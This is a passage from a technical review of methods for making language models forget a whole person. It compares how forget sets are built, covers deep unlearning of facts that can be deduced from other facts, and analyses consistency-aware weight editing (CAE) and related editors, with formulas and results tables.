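In 2024, Ma and colleagues measured how much the sample matters. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU's invented authors, each of whom has a complete target set of 20 questions and answers. They then removed 20 authors, one at a time, using two different forget sets.

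In the ideal case, Ma and colleagues used the target set itself as the forget set. In the realistic case, they had the model write 20 question-answer pairs, starting from the author's name. The model then checked each answer five times, with the options "yes" and "no" in shuffled order, and they kept only the pairs it confirmed every time.

The table shows TOFU's forget quality and the average probability the model still assigned to the true answers. NPO and preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a refusal, also used training material that the model was meant to retain.

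| Method | Forget quality, ideal ↑ | Forget quality, self-generated ↑ | True answers, ideal ↓ | True answers, self-generated ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient difference | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| KL minimisation | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

NPO had the best forget quality in the ideal case and the worst with the self-generated questions. With those questions, the true answers kept about half their probability. Ma and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly remove what is in the forget set and generalise poorly to the rest of the entity, so they amount to instance-level unlearning. The forget quality values are less informative than they look, because even the original model scored 0.03 and a test on only 20 questions has little statistical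 power.

To find out what was wrong with the self-generated sets, they defined *knowledge coverage*. They matched each pair in the forget set to the most similar pair in the target set, using BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's vectors. If $M(j)$ is the highest similarity among the pairs matched to target pair $j$, or zero if there are none, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S_T|}\sum_{j=1}^{|S_T|} M(j).$$

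The 20 self-generated pairs covered 0.31 of the target set. Replacing a quarter of them with pairs from the target set raised coverage to 0.45, and replacing half raised it to 0.60. Forget quality rose with coverage for most methods, while model utility stayed about the same.

Enlarging the set was less effective. Going from 10 to 40 self-generated pairs raised coverage from 0.21 to 0.41, but part of that gain comes simply from having more pairs, since ten can match at most half of a target set of 20. Generating the larger set took an average of 36 rounds of questioning instead of one. Forget quality improved, but every method except preference optimisation did more damage to model utility.

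These experiments used models that are now old and did not test any knowledge editing methods. Later work still finds that coverage matters, but uses better ways to achieve it than asking the model to write questions about a name.

### Collecting facts from Wikidata

Han and colleagues look the entity up in Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They retrieve its *one-hop* facts, which connect it directly to something else, such as a birthplace or a film. They use templates to turn these triples into prompts, then paraphrase the prompts with a text generation model. The original prompts and the paraphrases form the pool for the edit.

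This works for film stars, but most private individuals have no Wikidata entry, and neither do TOFU's invented authors. Han and colleagues used 20 examples per TOFU author, the same as the number of questions in the benchmark for each. If the examples were those same questions, the test corresponds to the ideal case of Ma and colleagues and gives little evidence of how well the method works from a sample.

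### Selecting prompts by their keys

Some prompts in the pool are redundant, and others may pull the update in conflicting directions. To choose among them, Han and colleagues compute the key $k_j$ of each prompt at the last subject token and put the keys in the columns of a matrix $K_f$. The singular value decomposition $K_f = U\Sigma V^\top$ then gives a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of $U$, in order of how much of the keys' total squared length lies along them. Each prompt's score is the length of its key's projection onto the first $r$ directions:

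$$\text{score}(j) = \lVert U_{:,1:r}^\top k_j \rVert_2.$$

They sort the prompts by score and keep the highest-scoring ones until their cumulative "projection energy" exceeds a threshold $\tau$, for example 95 per cent. (The paper uses $r$ both for the number of directions and for the number of prompts kept, so the exact procedure is somewhat unclear.)

A small example shows which prompts this rule prefers. Suppose there are ten keys: four at $(1, 0.1)$, four at $(1, -0.1)$, one at $(1, 0)$ and one at $(0, 1)$. Then

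$$K_fK_f^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.08 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the first direction is $(1, 0)$. If the rule keeps only this direction, the first nine keys all score 1 and the tenth scores 0. The nine nearly identical prompts stay in the forget set, and the only unusual one is dropped.

Keeping both directions doesn't solve the problem, because the score is then the length of the key, and all ten keys have almost the same length. A prompt doesn't score higher in either case for covering something the others miss. A rule designed for coverage could choose one key and then repeatedly add the key with the largest component outside the directions already chosen. If it began with $(1, 0.1)$, it would choose $(0, 1)$ next.

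The formula therefore seems to favour typical prompts over coverage. Han and colleagues did not measure this effect, which is deduced from the formula. It may be weaker in practice because real keys have thousands of entries.

Words after the name don't affect the key, so the rule can only distinguish prompts by the text before the name. If most templates begin with the name, the rule could drop a question such as "Which film school did Jackie Chan attend?" as an outlier, even though users are likely to ask questions in that form.

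Dropping outliers may also help. A key far from the entity's other keys may be closer to the keys of other subjects, and editing it would then damage what the model knows about those subjects.

### How many prompts are enough?

Han and colleagues' results fit this second argument. Using Llama 3 8B and ten people from RWKU, they varied the number of prompts from 20 to 100 and compared their selected prompts with randomly chosen ones. The selected prompts consistently preserved more knowledge of the neighbours, with similar or slightly better forgetting. With 50 prompts, the forget score on direct questions, where lower is better, was 7.5 for selected prompts and 8.0 for random ones. They also average the neighbour score with 100 minus the forget score, and on this measure selected prompts scored 76.1 and random ones 72.4.

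More prompts generally improved forgetting but reduced knowledge of the neighbours. Han and colleagues got their best result, a score of 77.5, with 70 prompts. They label this score "All". Elsewhere in their paper, "All" is the forget score, where lower is better, so it must be a different measure here. They say the 70 prompts cover ten aspects of a person, such as the birthday, in five wordings each, but that makes only 50 prompts.

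They also replaced the Wikidata prompts with prompts written by ChatGPT, again for ten people. The scores are RWKU's.

| ChatGPT prompts | Blanks ↓ | Questions ↓ | Adversarial ↓ | Neighbour blanks ↑ | Neighbour questions ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 93.4 | 82.0 |
| 50 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 22.9 | 66.9 | 61.7 |
| 60 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 22.9 | 67.7 | 60.0 |
| 70 | 13.5 | 10.7 | 18.8 | 72.7 | 67.7 |

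Han and colleagues conclude that the source of the prompts doesn't matter as long as the set is well chosen. This seems about right for forgetting. In their main ten-person test, the forget scores after unlearning were 10.2, 9.5 and 19.1 on the same three types of probe. But the neighbour scores were only 55.7 and 51.2, about 17 points lower than with 70 ChatGPT prompts. The scores before unlearning were almost the same in both tests, so the source or wording of the prompts may well affect how much else the model loses.

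The neighbour scores in the table are also highest with the most prompts, the opposite of the general trend that Han and colleagues report. With only ten people, either pattern could be partly due to chance.

### Opt-Out: hundreds of questions per person

Choi and colleagues try to cover nearly everything about a person instead of choosing a small sample. Their dataset, ELUDe, covers 20 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They gave GPT-4o each paragraph of a person's page, asked for as many questions and answers as possible, and removed near-duplicates. This produced 15,651 question-answer pairs, or about 780 per person.

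ELUDe also has 90,954 pairs about 144 neighbouring people, whom the model should still know. For each target, Choi and colleagues chose ten neighbours from the most viewed pages that both link to the target's page and are linked from it. Compared with training only on general instructions, training on these pairs clearly helped the model retain other knowledge and made little difference to forgetting.

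Their unlearning method, Opt-Out, trains the model on all of this data. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}} + \lambda\, SW_p(\theta, \theta_0),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$ is the NPO loss on the forget set and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}$ is the ordinary training loss on retained material. The last term penalises the *sliced Wasserstein distance* between the current weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. A Wasserstein distance measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, as if moving piles of earth, and the sliced version approximates it from random one-dimensional projections. Choi and colleagues intend this penalty to allow large changes to weights that matter for forgetting while limiting changes to the others.

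On Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five people to be forgotten, Opt-Out raised forget quality (which combines answer probability, ROUGE and truth ratio) from 45.5 to 87.8 out of 100, while the score for retained knowledge fell from 51.2 to 46.6. Without the Wasserstein term, forget quality was 82.6 and the retained-knowledge score was the same. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still produce gibberish after unlearning.

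Even this experiment doesn't show how far forgetting extends beyond the sample, because training and the forget quality measurement both use the whole forget set. A large forget set is less likely to omit facts, but any facts it omits are also missing from the test.

### Drawing the forget set from the model

Wikipedia describes what is publicly known about a person, which may differ from what a particular model has learned. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, therefore draw the forget set from the model. They also want to spare users from submitting the private information that they want removed, and to stop attackers from submitting forget sets about other people. Their method, MAGE, needs only a name or a short description. It works as follows:

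1. It asks the model ten times for short statements about the person and extracts the names, dates and works that they mention. It keeps an item if it appears in at least a fifth of the responses for real people, or three tenths for TOFU's authors.
2. It asks how each of these items relates to the person and repeats the extraction. The result is a graph in which a link has more weight if the model mentions the second item more often when asked about the first.
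3. It takes random walks through the graph, starting from the person. The walks favour strong links but avoid items that they have already visited often.
4. For each pair of adjacent items on a walk, the model writes a statement that connects them and turns it into a question. For Taylor Swift, one example asks which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014.

Similar walks that avoid the person give questions about neighbours, which the model should still be able to answer.

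Li, Zhang and colleagues used eight people from RWKU to compare this forget set with ELUDe and with Ma and colleagues' self-questioning method. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with several existing unlearning methods. Each cell shows RWKU's forget score, then its neighbour score, both as percentages.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 / 69.0 | 67.8 / 69.0 |
| Self-questioning | 67.5 / 66.7 | 68.4 / 67.9 |
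| ELUDe | 57.0 / 65.4 | 36.9 / 45.3 |
| MAGE | 53.7 / 63.8 | 33.0 / 40.4 |

Self-questioning led to almost no forgetting here. MAGE did slightly better than ELUDe without using Wikipedia, but the model also lost slightly more knowledge of the neighbours. With NPO, both sets seriously damaged general knowledge. The TriviaQA score fell from 40.6 to 16.6 with MAGE and to 15.3 with ELUDe.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also compared what each method recovers about one of TOFU's invented authors. MAGE found his birth year, a literary prize and several of his books, all of which self-questioning missed, but it didn't find his parents' occupations, which self-questioning did. A model may contain facts that neither method recovers, and a forget set built from its answers will omit them. The graphs also differ between models, so each model needs its own forget set.

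Gradient ascent gave nearly the same results when Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion of correct statements in the forget set from 0 to 100 per cent. They suggest that it matters more whether the statements match what the model has memorised than whether they are correct. A simpler possible explanation is that the training suppresses the person's name regardless of what the question states. According to their description, the name is the answer to every question, and the training changes only the probability of the answer.

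Questions of this kind test the link from the song to the singer, which prompts that start from the name could miss. But they are harder to use with an editor. The question about *Blank Space* doesn't contain Taylor Swift's name, so the editor would have to take its key from the song's title. Writing a refusal there could damage what the model knows about the song. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested only methods that train the model.

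### Facts that follow from other facts

A forget set can contain every fact that someone wants removed and still be insufficient if the model can deduce one of them from the facts it still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an invented family. A model forgets that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but still knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Under the paper's family rules, these two facts imply the forgotten one.

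Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts that the model knew, $U$ the facts that an unlearning method removed and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of logical rules. The *deductive closure* $\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U, \mathcal{R})$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them. *Deep unlearning* of a fact $k$ requires that

$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U, \mathcal{R}).$$

There are usually several ways to achieve this. A *minimal* deep unlearning set $U^*$ is one from which no fact can be left out. Wu and colleagues measure *recall*, the share of such a set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

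$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

*Accuracy* is the share of facts outside this set that the model still knows. If a model knows only the three facts about the Ross family, each minimal set contains the target fact and one of the other two. Removing the target alone gives a recall of one half and an accuracy of 1, while removing all three gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

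Wu and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and two other unlearning methods on four models. Their dataset has 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. The methods could remove a single target fact without much damage, but they either failed to reach high recall or lost more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. The methods worked better on larger models.

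Removing a whole entity changes this problem. In the family rules that Wu and colleagues list, a conclusion about Camila always depends on at least one fact that mentions her, so a model that had lost every such fact could not use these rules to deduce anything about her. But some of these facts are also about other people, such as the name of Xavier's wife. An update built from prompts that start with Camila's name may not change the model's answer to a question about Xavier.

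Real models can also reason in ways that family rules don't cover. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes six routes to a forgotten fact, such as using an alias, combining several conditions and ruling out the alternatives. Models may be unsure of the facts, so *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) accounts for the model's confidence when searching for related facts from which the target could be inferred.

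Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, turn this kind of search into a way of building the forget set. Their method, DUMIC, looks for chains of facts that lead from the subject of the target fact to its object. It asks the model about related entities and also decodes entities from the model's intermediate layers that its answers leave out. A language model then checks whether each chain really supports the target fact. Finally, DUMIC chooses the set of facts $C$ that breaks every chain at the lowest total cost,

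$$C^* = \arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. It therefore tends to keep the facts of which the model is most confident.

Suppose the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model can infer this from their shared father, Arthur, or from their shared mother, Molly. If its confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.6 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's, then the cut that blocks both inferences with the lowest total confidence removes the two facts about Ginny's parents, for a total of 1.3. These two facts are added to the forget set along with the target fact, and any unlearning method can then use that set.

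Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter books with Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They report that it produced much deeper forgetting than removing the target facts alone, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. The result still depends on the search, because any chain it misses stays intact.

Finding the smallest set of facts to delete is less useful when the target is a whole entity, since every fact about the entity must be removed anyway. It is harder to decide how much to remove from what the model knows about other entities. RWKU's example about *The Shining* suggests one boundary, which is to remove only the link to Stephen King. A forget set for Jackie Chan would then need both prompts that begin with his name and prompts about *Rush Hour* whose answer is his name.

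## How are many prompts combined into one consistent update?

Given a set of prompts about Jackie Chan, MEMIT would search for a separate vector for each prompt and combine the vectors only at the end, in the formula for the weight change. Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE), which Han and colleagues developed for entity-level unlearning, keeps MEMIT's formula but adds a *consistency term* to the search. This term ties the vector for each prompt to the results for the prompts before it.

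### The algorithm

CAE starts from the selected prompts $x_1, \dots, x_r$ and a refusal $o^{\text{null}}$, such as "Unknown". If $L$ is the last layer to be edited, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the model on each prompt. At the last subject token, it reads the key $k_j$ in the layer to be edited and the hidden state $h_j$ in layer $L$.
2. For each prompt in turn, it looks for a residual $\delta_j$ that makes the model refuse when added to $h_j$. The consistency term applies here, and the weights stay as they were.
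3. It gives layer $\ell$ a share of each residual, $r_j^{\ell} = \delta_j/(L-\ell+1)$, and puts these shares in the columns of a matrix $R$.
4. It computes the weight change with MEMIT's formula, $\Delta^{\ell} = RK_f^\top(K_rK_r^\top + K_fK_f^\top)^{-1}$, and adds it to $W_{\text{out}}^{\ell}$. The columns of $K_f$ are the prompts' keys, and $K_r$ holds the keys to preserve, which CAE samples from Wikipedia.
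5. It moves up one layer, reads the new keys, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has edited layer $L$.

In the step 3 formula, $\delta_j$ presumably stands for the change still missing before each layer is updated. MEMIT measures it this way, and Han and colleagues follow MEMIT at this step. If $\delta_j$ were the original residual at every layer, six layers would together supply $\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \dots + 1 = 2.45$ times the intended change.

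According to the formulas in the CAE paper, CAE finds the residuals one after another and doesn't revise earlier ones in light of later prompts, although the paper calls the search "joint optimization".

### The two losses

The first loss asks for a refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} -\log P\!\left(o^{\text{null}} \mid x_j;\, h_j + \delta_j\right).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives the refusal after prompt $x_j$ when $h_j + \delta_j$ replaces the original state in layer $L$. The loss is small when the model is likely to refuse on every prompt.

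The second loss is the consistency term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cons}} = \lambda_{\text{cons}}\left\lVert (h_j + \delta_j) - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=1}^{j-1}(h_k + \delta_k)\right\rVert^2.$$

The sum runs over the prompts that CAE has already processed, so the fraction in front of it gives the mean of their edited states. The constant $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Han and colleagues use 0.05. For each prompt, CAE chooses the $\delta_j$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cons}}$. The first prompt has no predecessors, so only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ applies to it.

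A weight of 0.05 can still produce a strong penalty, because the squared distance adds up over all the entries of the hidden state, of which Llama 3 8B has 4,096. If an edited state differs from the mean by 0.1 in every entry, the penalty is about 2.05, as much as the refusal loss for a single prompt that the model refuses with a probability of 13 per cent. Only one term in the refusal loss depends on $\delta_j$, and if the code keeps the factor $1/r$, a set of 70 prompts makes that term 70 times weaker relative to the penalty.

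Neither loss includes the term that limits essence drift, a term that would work against forgetting an entity. But MEMIT uses such a term in practice and omits it from its published formula, so we can't tell from the published losses whether CAE uses one too.

### What the term aligns

Han and colleagues describe the consistency term as aligning the residuals, but their formula compares the edited states $h_j + \delta_j$. These can agree when the residuals do not. Take two prompts with

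$$h_1 = (2, 0),\quad \delta_1 = (-1, 1), \qquad h_2 = (0, 2),\quad \delta_2 = (1, -1).$$

Both edited states are $(1, 1)$, so the consistency term is zero even though the residuals are exact opposites. If both residuals were $(1, 1)$ instead, the edited states would be $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. The squared distance between them would be 8, so the term would penalise identical residuals.

In Han and colleagues' plot of vectors from four editors, CAE's vectors form the tightest cluster. The plotted vectors are labeled $z$, which in descriptions of MEMIT usually means the edited state $h + \delta$. If Han and colleagues use it in the same sense, the tight cluster confirms that the penalty had the effect its formula specifies, but doesn't show that the residuals agree.

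### Why agreement should help

The benefit is clearest for prompts that are identical through the end of the name, such as "Jackie Chan was born in" and "Jackie Chan starred in". These prompts have the same key and the same hidden state at "Chan" ($h_1 = h_2$), so their edited states are equal exactly when their residuals are equal.

MEMIT's formula requires equal residuals when prompts share a key. With $a = k^\top C^{-1}k = 1$, as in the earlier calculation, each of 70 prompts would receive 98.6 per cent of its residual if all the residuals were equal, but only 1.4 per cent if they were perpendicular.

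Dai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for keys that are close but not identical. They write the error for fact $i$, the difference between the change it receives and the change it needs, as

$$e_i = \sum_{j\in S}\beta_{ij}(r_j - r_i) + \sum_{j\in T}\beta_{ij}r_j,$$

where $S$ contains the facts about the same subject, $T$ contains all the others, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the weight of residual $j$ in the change for fact $i$. The second sum is usually small because different subjects have nearly perpendicular keys. The first sum shrinks as the residuals for one subject become more alike. (The equation is exact only if the weights within $S$ add up to 1.) It contains differences between residuals, not between edited states.

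Agreement might also lead the model to refuse questions about facts outside the forget set, though this is a conjecture. A residual computed from the birthplace prompt alone can produce a refusal by changing only what later layers use to predict a birthplace. If the film prompt has to end near the same state and also produce a refusal, the search favours states that work for both relations. A state that leads to refusals for dozens of relations may well do so for an unlisted one. The losses don't guarantee this, since the shared state could still carry information that none of the prompts covered.

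### When the difference between states and residuals matters

Han and colleagues did not examine this difference. The following analysis is deduced from MEMIT's formula, not measured.

Suppose two prompts have keys with the same value of $a$ and an overlap of $s$, which is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys that don't affect each other. Split their residuals into a common part $m$ and a difference $d$, so that $\delta_1 = m + d$ and $\delta_2 = m - d$. In a single layer, the formula changes the output for the first prompt by

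$$\Delta k_1 = \frac{a(1+s)}{1+a(1+s)}\,m + \frac{a(1-s)}{1+a(1-s)}\,d.$$

For the second prompt, the sign of $d$ is reversed. With $a = 1$, the formula delivers these shares:

| Overlap of the keys | Share of the common part | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

The two residuals in the example are opposite, so they have no common part. With an overlap of 0.9, the edit would move the first state only from $(2, 0)$ to about $(1.91, 0.09)$, even though the search ended with a consistency term of zero.

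An edit that brings different states to the same point has to remove the differences between them. MEMIT's formula can do this if the keys are clearly different, and there is nothing to remove if the original states are the same. Problems arise when the states differ considerably but the keys overlap strongly. This is probably uncommon, because the key comes from the token's own state in the layer below, so similar keys usually go with similar states. It is most likely when the words before the name differ between prompts. The rule for selecting prompts seems to favour typical keys, which should reduce the spread further.

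Aligning the residuals directly would not necessarily be better. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, tested something close to this for ordinary editing. Their method leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is running. It replaces the last token's final hidden state $h$ with

$$m(h) = Ah + b.$$

The update maps each state $h$ from a prompt about the old fact to $Ah + b$. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are chosen so that the mapped states have the same mean and covariance as states that lead to the new answers. If $A$ is the identity matrix, the update adds the same residual $b$ to every state. If $A$ is zero, every state ends at $b$, which is what a very strong consistency term in CAE would produce.

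Scialanga and colleagues compared their fitted map with adding the same vector to every state. On CounterFact, the single vector changed the answer for 35.5 per cent of rephrased prompts on GPT-2 XL and 40.7 per cent on Llama-2-7B, while the fitted map changed it for 84.9 and 82.0 per cent. Equal residuals were clearly worse here, but SAKE doesn't have to write its changes into weights that several prompts share. The experiment also didn't test $A = 0$, so it doesn't show that aligning states is better.

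### Does the order of the prompts matter?

The running mean gives early prompts more influence than late ones, because each edited state affects all the states edited after it.

The order of the prompts can change the result. Suppose three prompts, used separately, would move the state to the points 0, 4 and 4 on a line. Suppose also that the two losses are balanced, so that each edited state ends halfway between the point its prompt alone would give and the running mean. In the order 0, 4, 4, the edited states are 0, 2 and 2.5, which average 1.5. In the order 4, 4, 0, they are 4, 4 and 2, which average 3.3. Without the consistency term, the average would be 2.7 in either order.

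Han and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 by shuffling the 70 prompts for each entity four times. These are the RWKU scores after unlearning:

| Order | Blanks ↓ | Questions ↓ | Adversarial ↓ | Neighbour blanks ↑ | Neighbour questions ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 59.4 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 20.5 | 57.9 | 49.7 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 6.5 | 18.6 | 56.9 | 48.1 |

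They conclude that CAE is hardly sensitive to the order. This is reasonable for the overall result, since the average of the neighbour score and 100 minus the forget score lies between 68.6 and 70.9 for all four orders. But that 2.3-point range is more than half of the 3.7 points that Han and colleagues gained by selecting 50 prompts instead of choosing them at random.

The third order also did worst on both goals in the fill-in-the-blank probes, leaving the most answers in place and doing the most damage to the neighbours' answers. Four orders are too few to show how badly an unlucky one could perform. A version of CAE that optimised all the residuals together, with a penalty on their distance from a common mean, would not depend on the order, but it would have to include every prompt throughout the search.

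### Other things that edits can share

CAE is one of several ways to make edits consistent. The others described here all come from work on changing facts, where each question needs a definite new answer. They include Robust Edit Pathway (REP), from Yan and colleagues; EAMET, from Dai and colleagues; and Comp-MEMIT, a baseline in the SAKE paper. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) adds related facts after the main edit.

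| Method | What it makes consistent | With what | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAE | Edited state for each prompt | Mean of earlier edited states | Forgetting |
| REP | Keys of rephrased names | Key used for the edit | Editing |
| EAMET | Similarities between residuals | Similarities between keys | Editing |
| Comp-MEMIT | Answers to related questions | New fact, in the same batch | Editing |
| K-Edit | Answers to related questions | New fact, after the main edit | Editing |

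### Aligning the keys

REP addresses the problem that different wordings of a name produce different keys. It leaves the editor's value alone and inserts a small trained network, an *adapter*, between the key and the edited matrix:

$$\hat k = f_{\text{gate}}(k)\, f_{\text{proj}}(k) + k.$$

The projection $f_{\text{proj}}$ moves the key, and the gate $f_{\text{gate}}$ determines for each token whether to apply that move. When the gate is closed, the key stays the same, which protects other subjects.

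Yan and colleagues train the adapter with two losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agg}} = -\left|\left(\frac{\hat k_s}{\lVert \hat k_s\rVert}\right)^{\!\top} C^{-1}k_*\right|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \operatorname{MSE}(\hat k_*, k_*).$$

The first loss makes different wordings consistent by pulling the key $k_s$ of a rephrased name towards the edited key $k_*$. It divides by the length of $\hat k_s$ because the adapter could otherwise lower the loss by making the key longer. The second loss, a mean squared error, only keeps the adapter from moving $k_*$ itself, despite its name.

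The tests changed one fact at a time in Llama-2-7B. For rephrased names that the adapter had not seen in training, REP raised ROME's success rate from 62.6 to 75.5 per cent and EMMET's from 60.9 to 82.9 per cent. Their scores for leaving related facts intact fell by 1.5 and 1.6 points respectively. The largest improvement in the paper, 66.4 points, was for names with their tokens shuffled, when the adapter had trained on the same shuffled versions. The corresponding gain for unseen versions was 26.0 points.

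REP's adapter could map "Jackie Chan" and a rephrased form of his name to the same key, while CAE looks for a refusal vector that works for many questions about him. Combining the two for unlearning seems possible, but Yan and colleagues say that editing several related facts is still an open question for REP.

### Aligning the residuals with the keys

EAMET's two penalties push residuals to be about as similar as their keys, instead of making them all the same. EAMET measures similarity by the cosine, and its squared-error penalty compares the residual $r_i$ of fact $i$ with those of the $M$ facts whose keys are most similar:

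$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}(i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\cos(r_i, r_j) - \cos(k_i, k_j)\right)^2.$$

The two opposite residuals in the CAE example have a cosine of $-1$. If their keys had a cosine of 0.9, EAMET's penalty would be $(-1.9)^2 = 3.61$, while CAE's term is zero. But cosines ignore length, so EAMET's penalty would be zero for two identical keys with residuals of $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$.

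Dai and colleagues offer some evidence that this alignment matters. After using MEMIT to edit 200 facts in Llama-2-7B, they tested the edits with five unrelated tokens before each prompt. Accuracy was 94 per cent for the ten facts whose residuals best matched their keys and 46 per cent for the ten that matched worst. This is only a correlation in a small sample, and some facts could be hard to edit for a reason that also makes their residuals unusual.

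EAMET also processes facts in sequence, so Dai and colleagues shuffled 10,000 facts three times. On CounterFact, where no facts share a subject, accuracy stayed within a point of the original 89.1 per cent. On zsRE, it fell from 89.5 to between 87.0 and 87.6 per cent, and accuracy on rephrased questions fell from 81.3 to between 76.1 and 77.5 per cent. Dai and colleagues suggest the original order helped because it kept facts about the same subject next to each other. In CAE, every prompt concerns the same entity, so this effect can't explain the differences between its four orders.

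### Adding related facts

In Comp-MEMIT, Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT the main edit together with ten prompts about its logical implications. For example, if an edit changes the US president, the answer to "The son of the US president is" has to change too. The new answers are logically consistent, but MEMIT still searches for each vector separately, with no alignment term.

They tested the edits on the Popular dataset, which contains 885 edits and their implications. The table shows percentages for Llama-2-7B.

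| Editor | Two-step questions, type I ↑ | Two-step questions, type II ↑ | Aliases ↑ | Other relations unchanged ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 27.5 | 8.3 | 47.7 | 29.9 |
| MEMIT | 5.8 | 9.3 | 42.4 | 24.5 |
| Comp-MEMIT | 17.2 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 48.8 |

Comp-MEMIT performed worse than ROME on every measure on GPT-2 XL, but it preserved other facts about the subject better than ROME on Llama-2-7B. Scialanga and colleagues overlook this exception when they say that Comp-MEMIT was worse on every measure. Their comparison with plain MEMIT is less informative because they applied all of plain MEMIT's edits at once but reset the model between edits for the other methods.

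The drop to 8.5 per cent on aliases is surprising, because an alias prompt should produce the same new fact as the main edit. Conflict between residuals may be the cause, since the eleven prompts refer to related knowledge but need different answers. Unlearning would give all eleven the same refusal, so Comp-MEMIT's failure doesn't show that large batches about one entity must fail. The last column also means the opposite in entity-level unlearning, where the subject's other facts should not survive.

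K-Edit adds related facts too, but in a second stage. For example, after the main edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, K-Edit looks up facts about Sunak in Wikidata and writes prompts such as "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is", with the answer Akshata Murty. The prompt does not name Sunak, so the model has to use the new fact to answer it. This *contextual edit* has a different key from the main edit because the editor takes the key from "Minister" instead of "Kingdom".

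Markowitz and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT-J and compared both orders of work on 3,000 questions that take two to four steps to answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Edits | Direct answers ↑ | Chain of thought ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Main edit only | 8.1 | 12.3 |
| Main and contextual edits together | 12.6 | 12.7 |
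| Contextual edits afterwards | 14.5 | 17.0 |

The standard errors are about 0.6 points, so the advantage of editing in two stages is fairly clear, especially with chain of thought. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that when the editor computes both kinds of edit at once, the model still links the phrase "United Kingdom Prime Minister" to Johnson. The editor may then change the model's information about Johnson's wife instead of linking the office to Sunak. They did not test this explanation directly.

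Contextual edits can also help with questions about facts they don't cover. When Markowitz and colleagues removed the facts that the test questions asked about from these edits, K-Edit still scored 11.5 per cent on direct answers and 14.8 per cent with chain of thought. Entity-level unlearning also needs edits to affect facts they don't cover, but this test required the model to use a new fact instead of losing old ones.

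The case for two stages is weaker in unlearning, because a refusal adds no new fact for later edits to use. Working in stages might still avoid unnecessary changes to the weights. CAE computes all its residuals from the original model, even for prompts that the model would already refuse after a smaller edit. An editor could instead start with a few prompts, test the rest, and compute new residuals only for those that still reveal a fact. However, each further stage could also damage what the model knows about other people.

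## How much does the joint update forget, and what else is lost?

On RWKU, CAE made models forget far more about a person than other editors did, but it also damaged their knowledge of related subjects more. Han and colleagues removed 100 famous people from two versions of Llama, one at a time, and averaged the results over the 100 edited models. In the table, "balance" is the average of the neighbour score and (100 minus the forget score). Methods that involve training could update all of the model's weights.

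| Method | Llama 3: forget ↓ | Neighbours ↑ | Balance ↑ | Llama 3.1: forget ↓ | Neighbours ↑ | Balance ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 55.6 | 67.9 | 79.7 | 55.9 |
| In-context unlearning | 12.8 | 55.7 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 19.4 | 53.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 68.6 | 36.9 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
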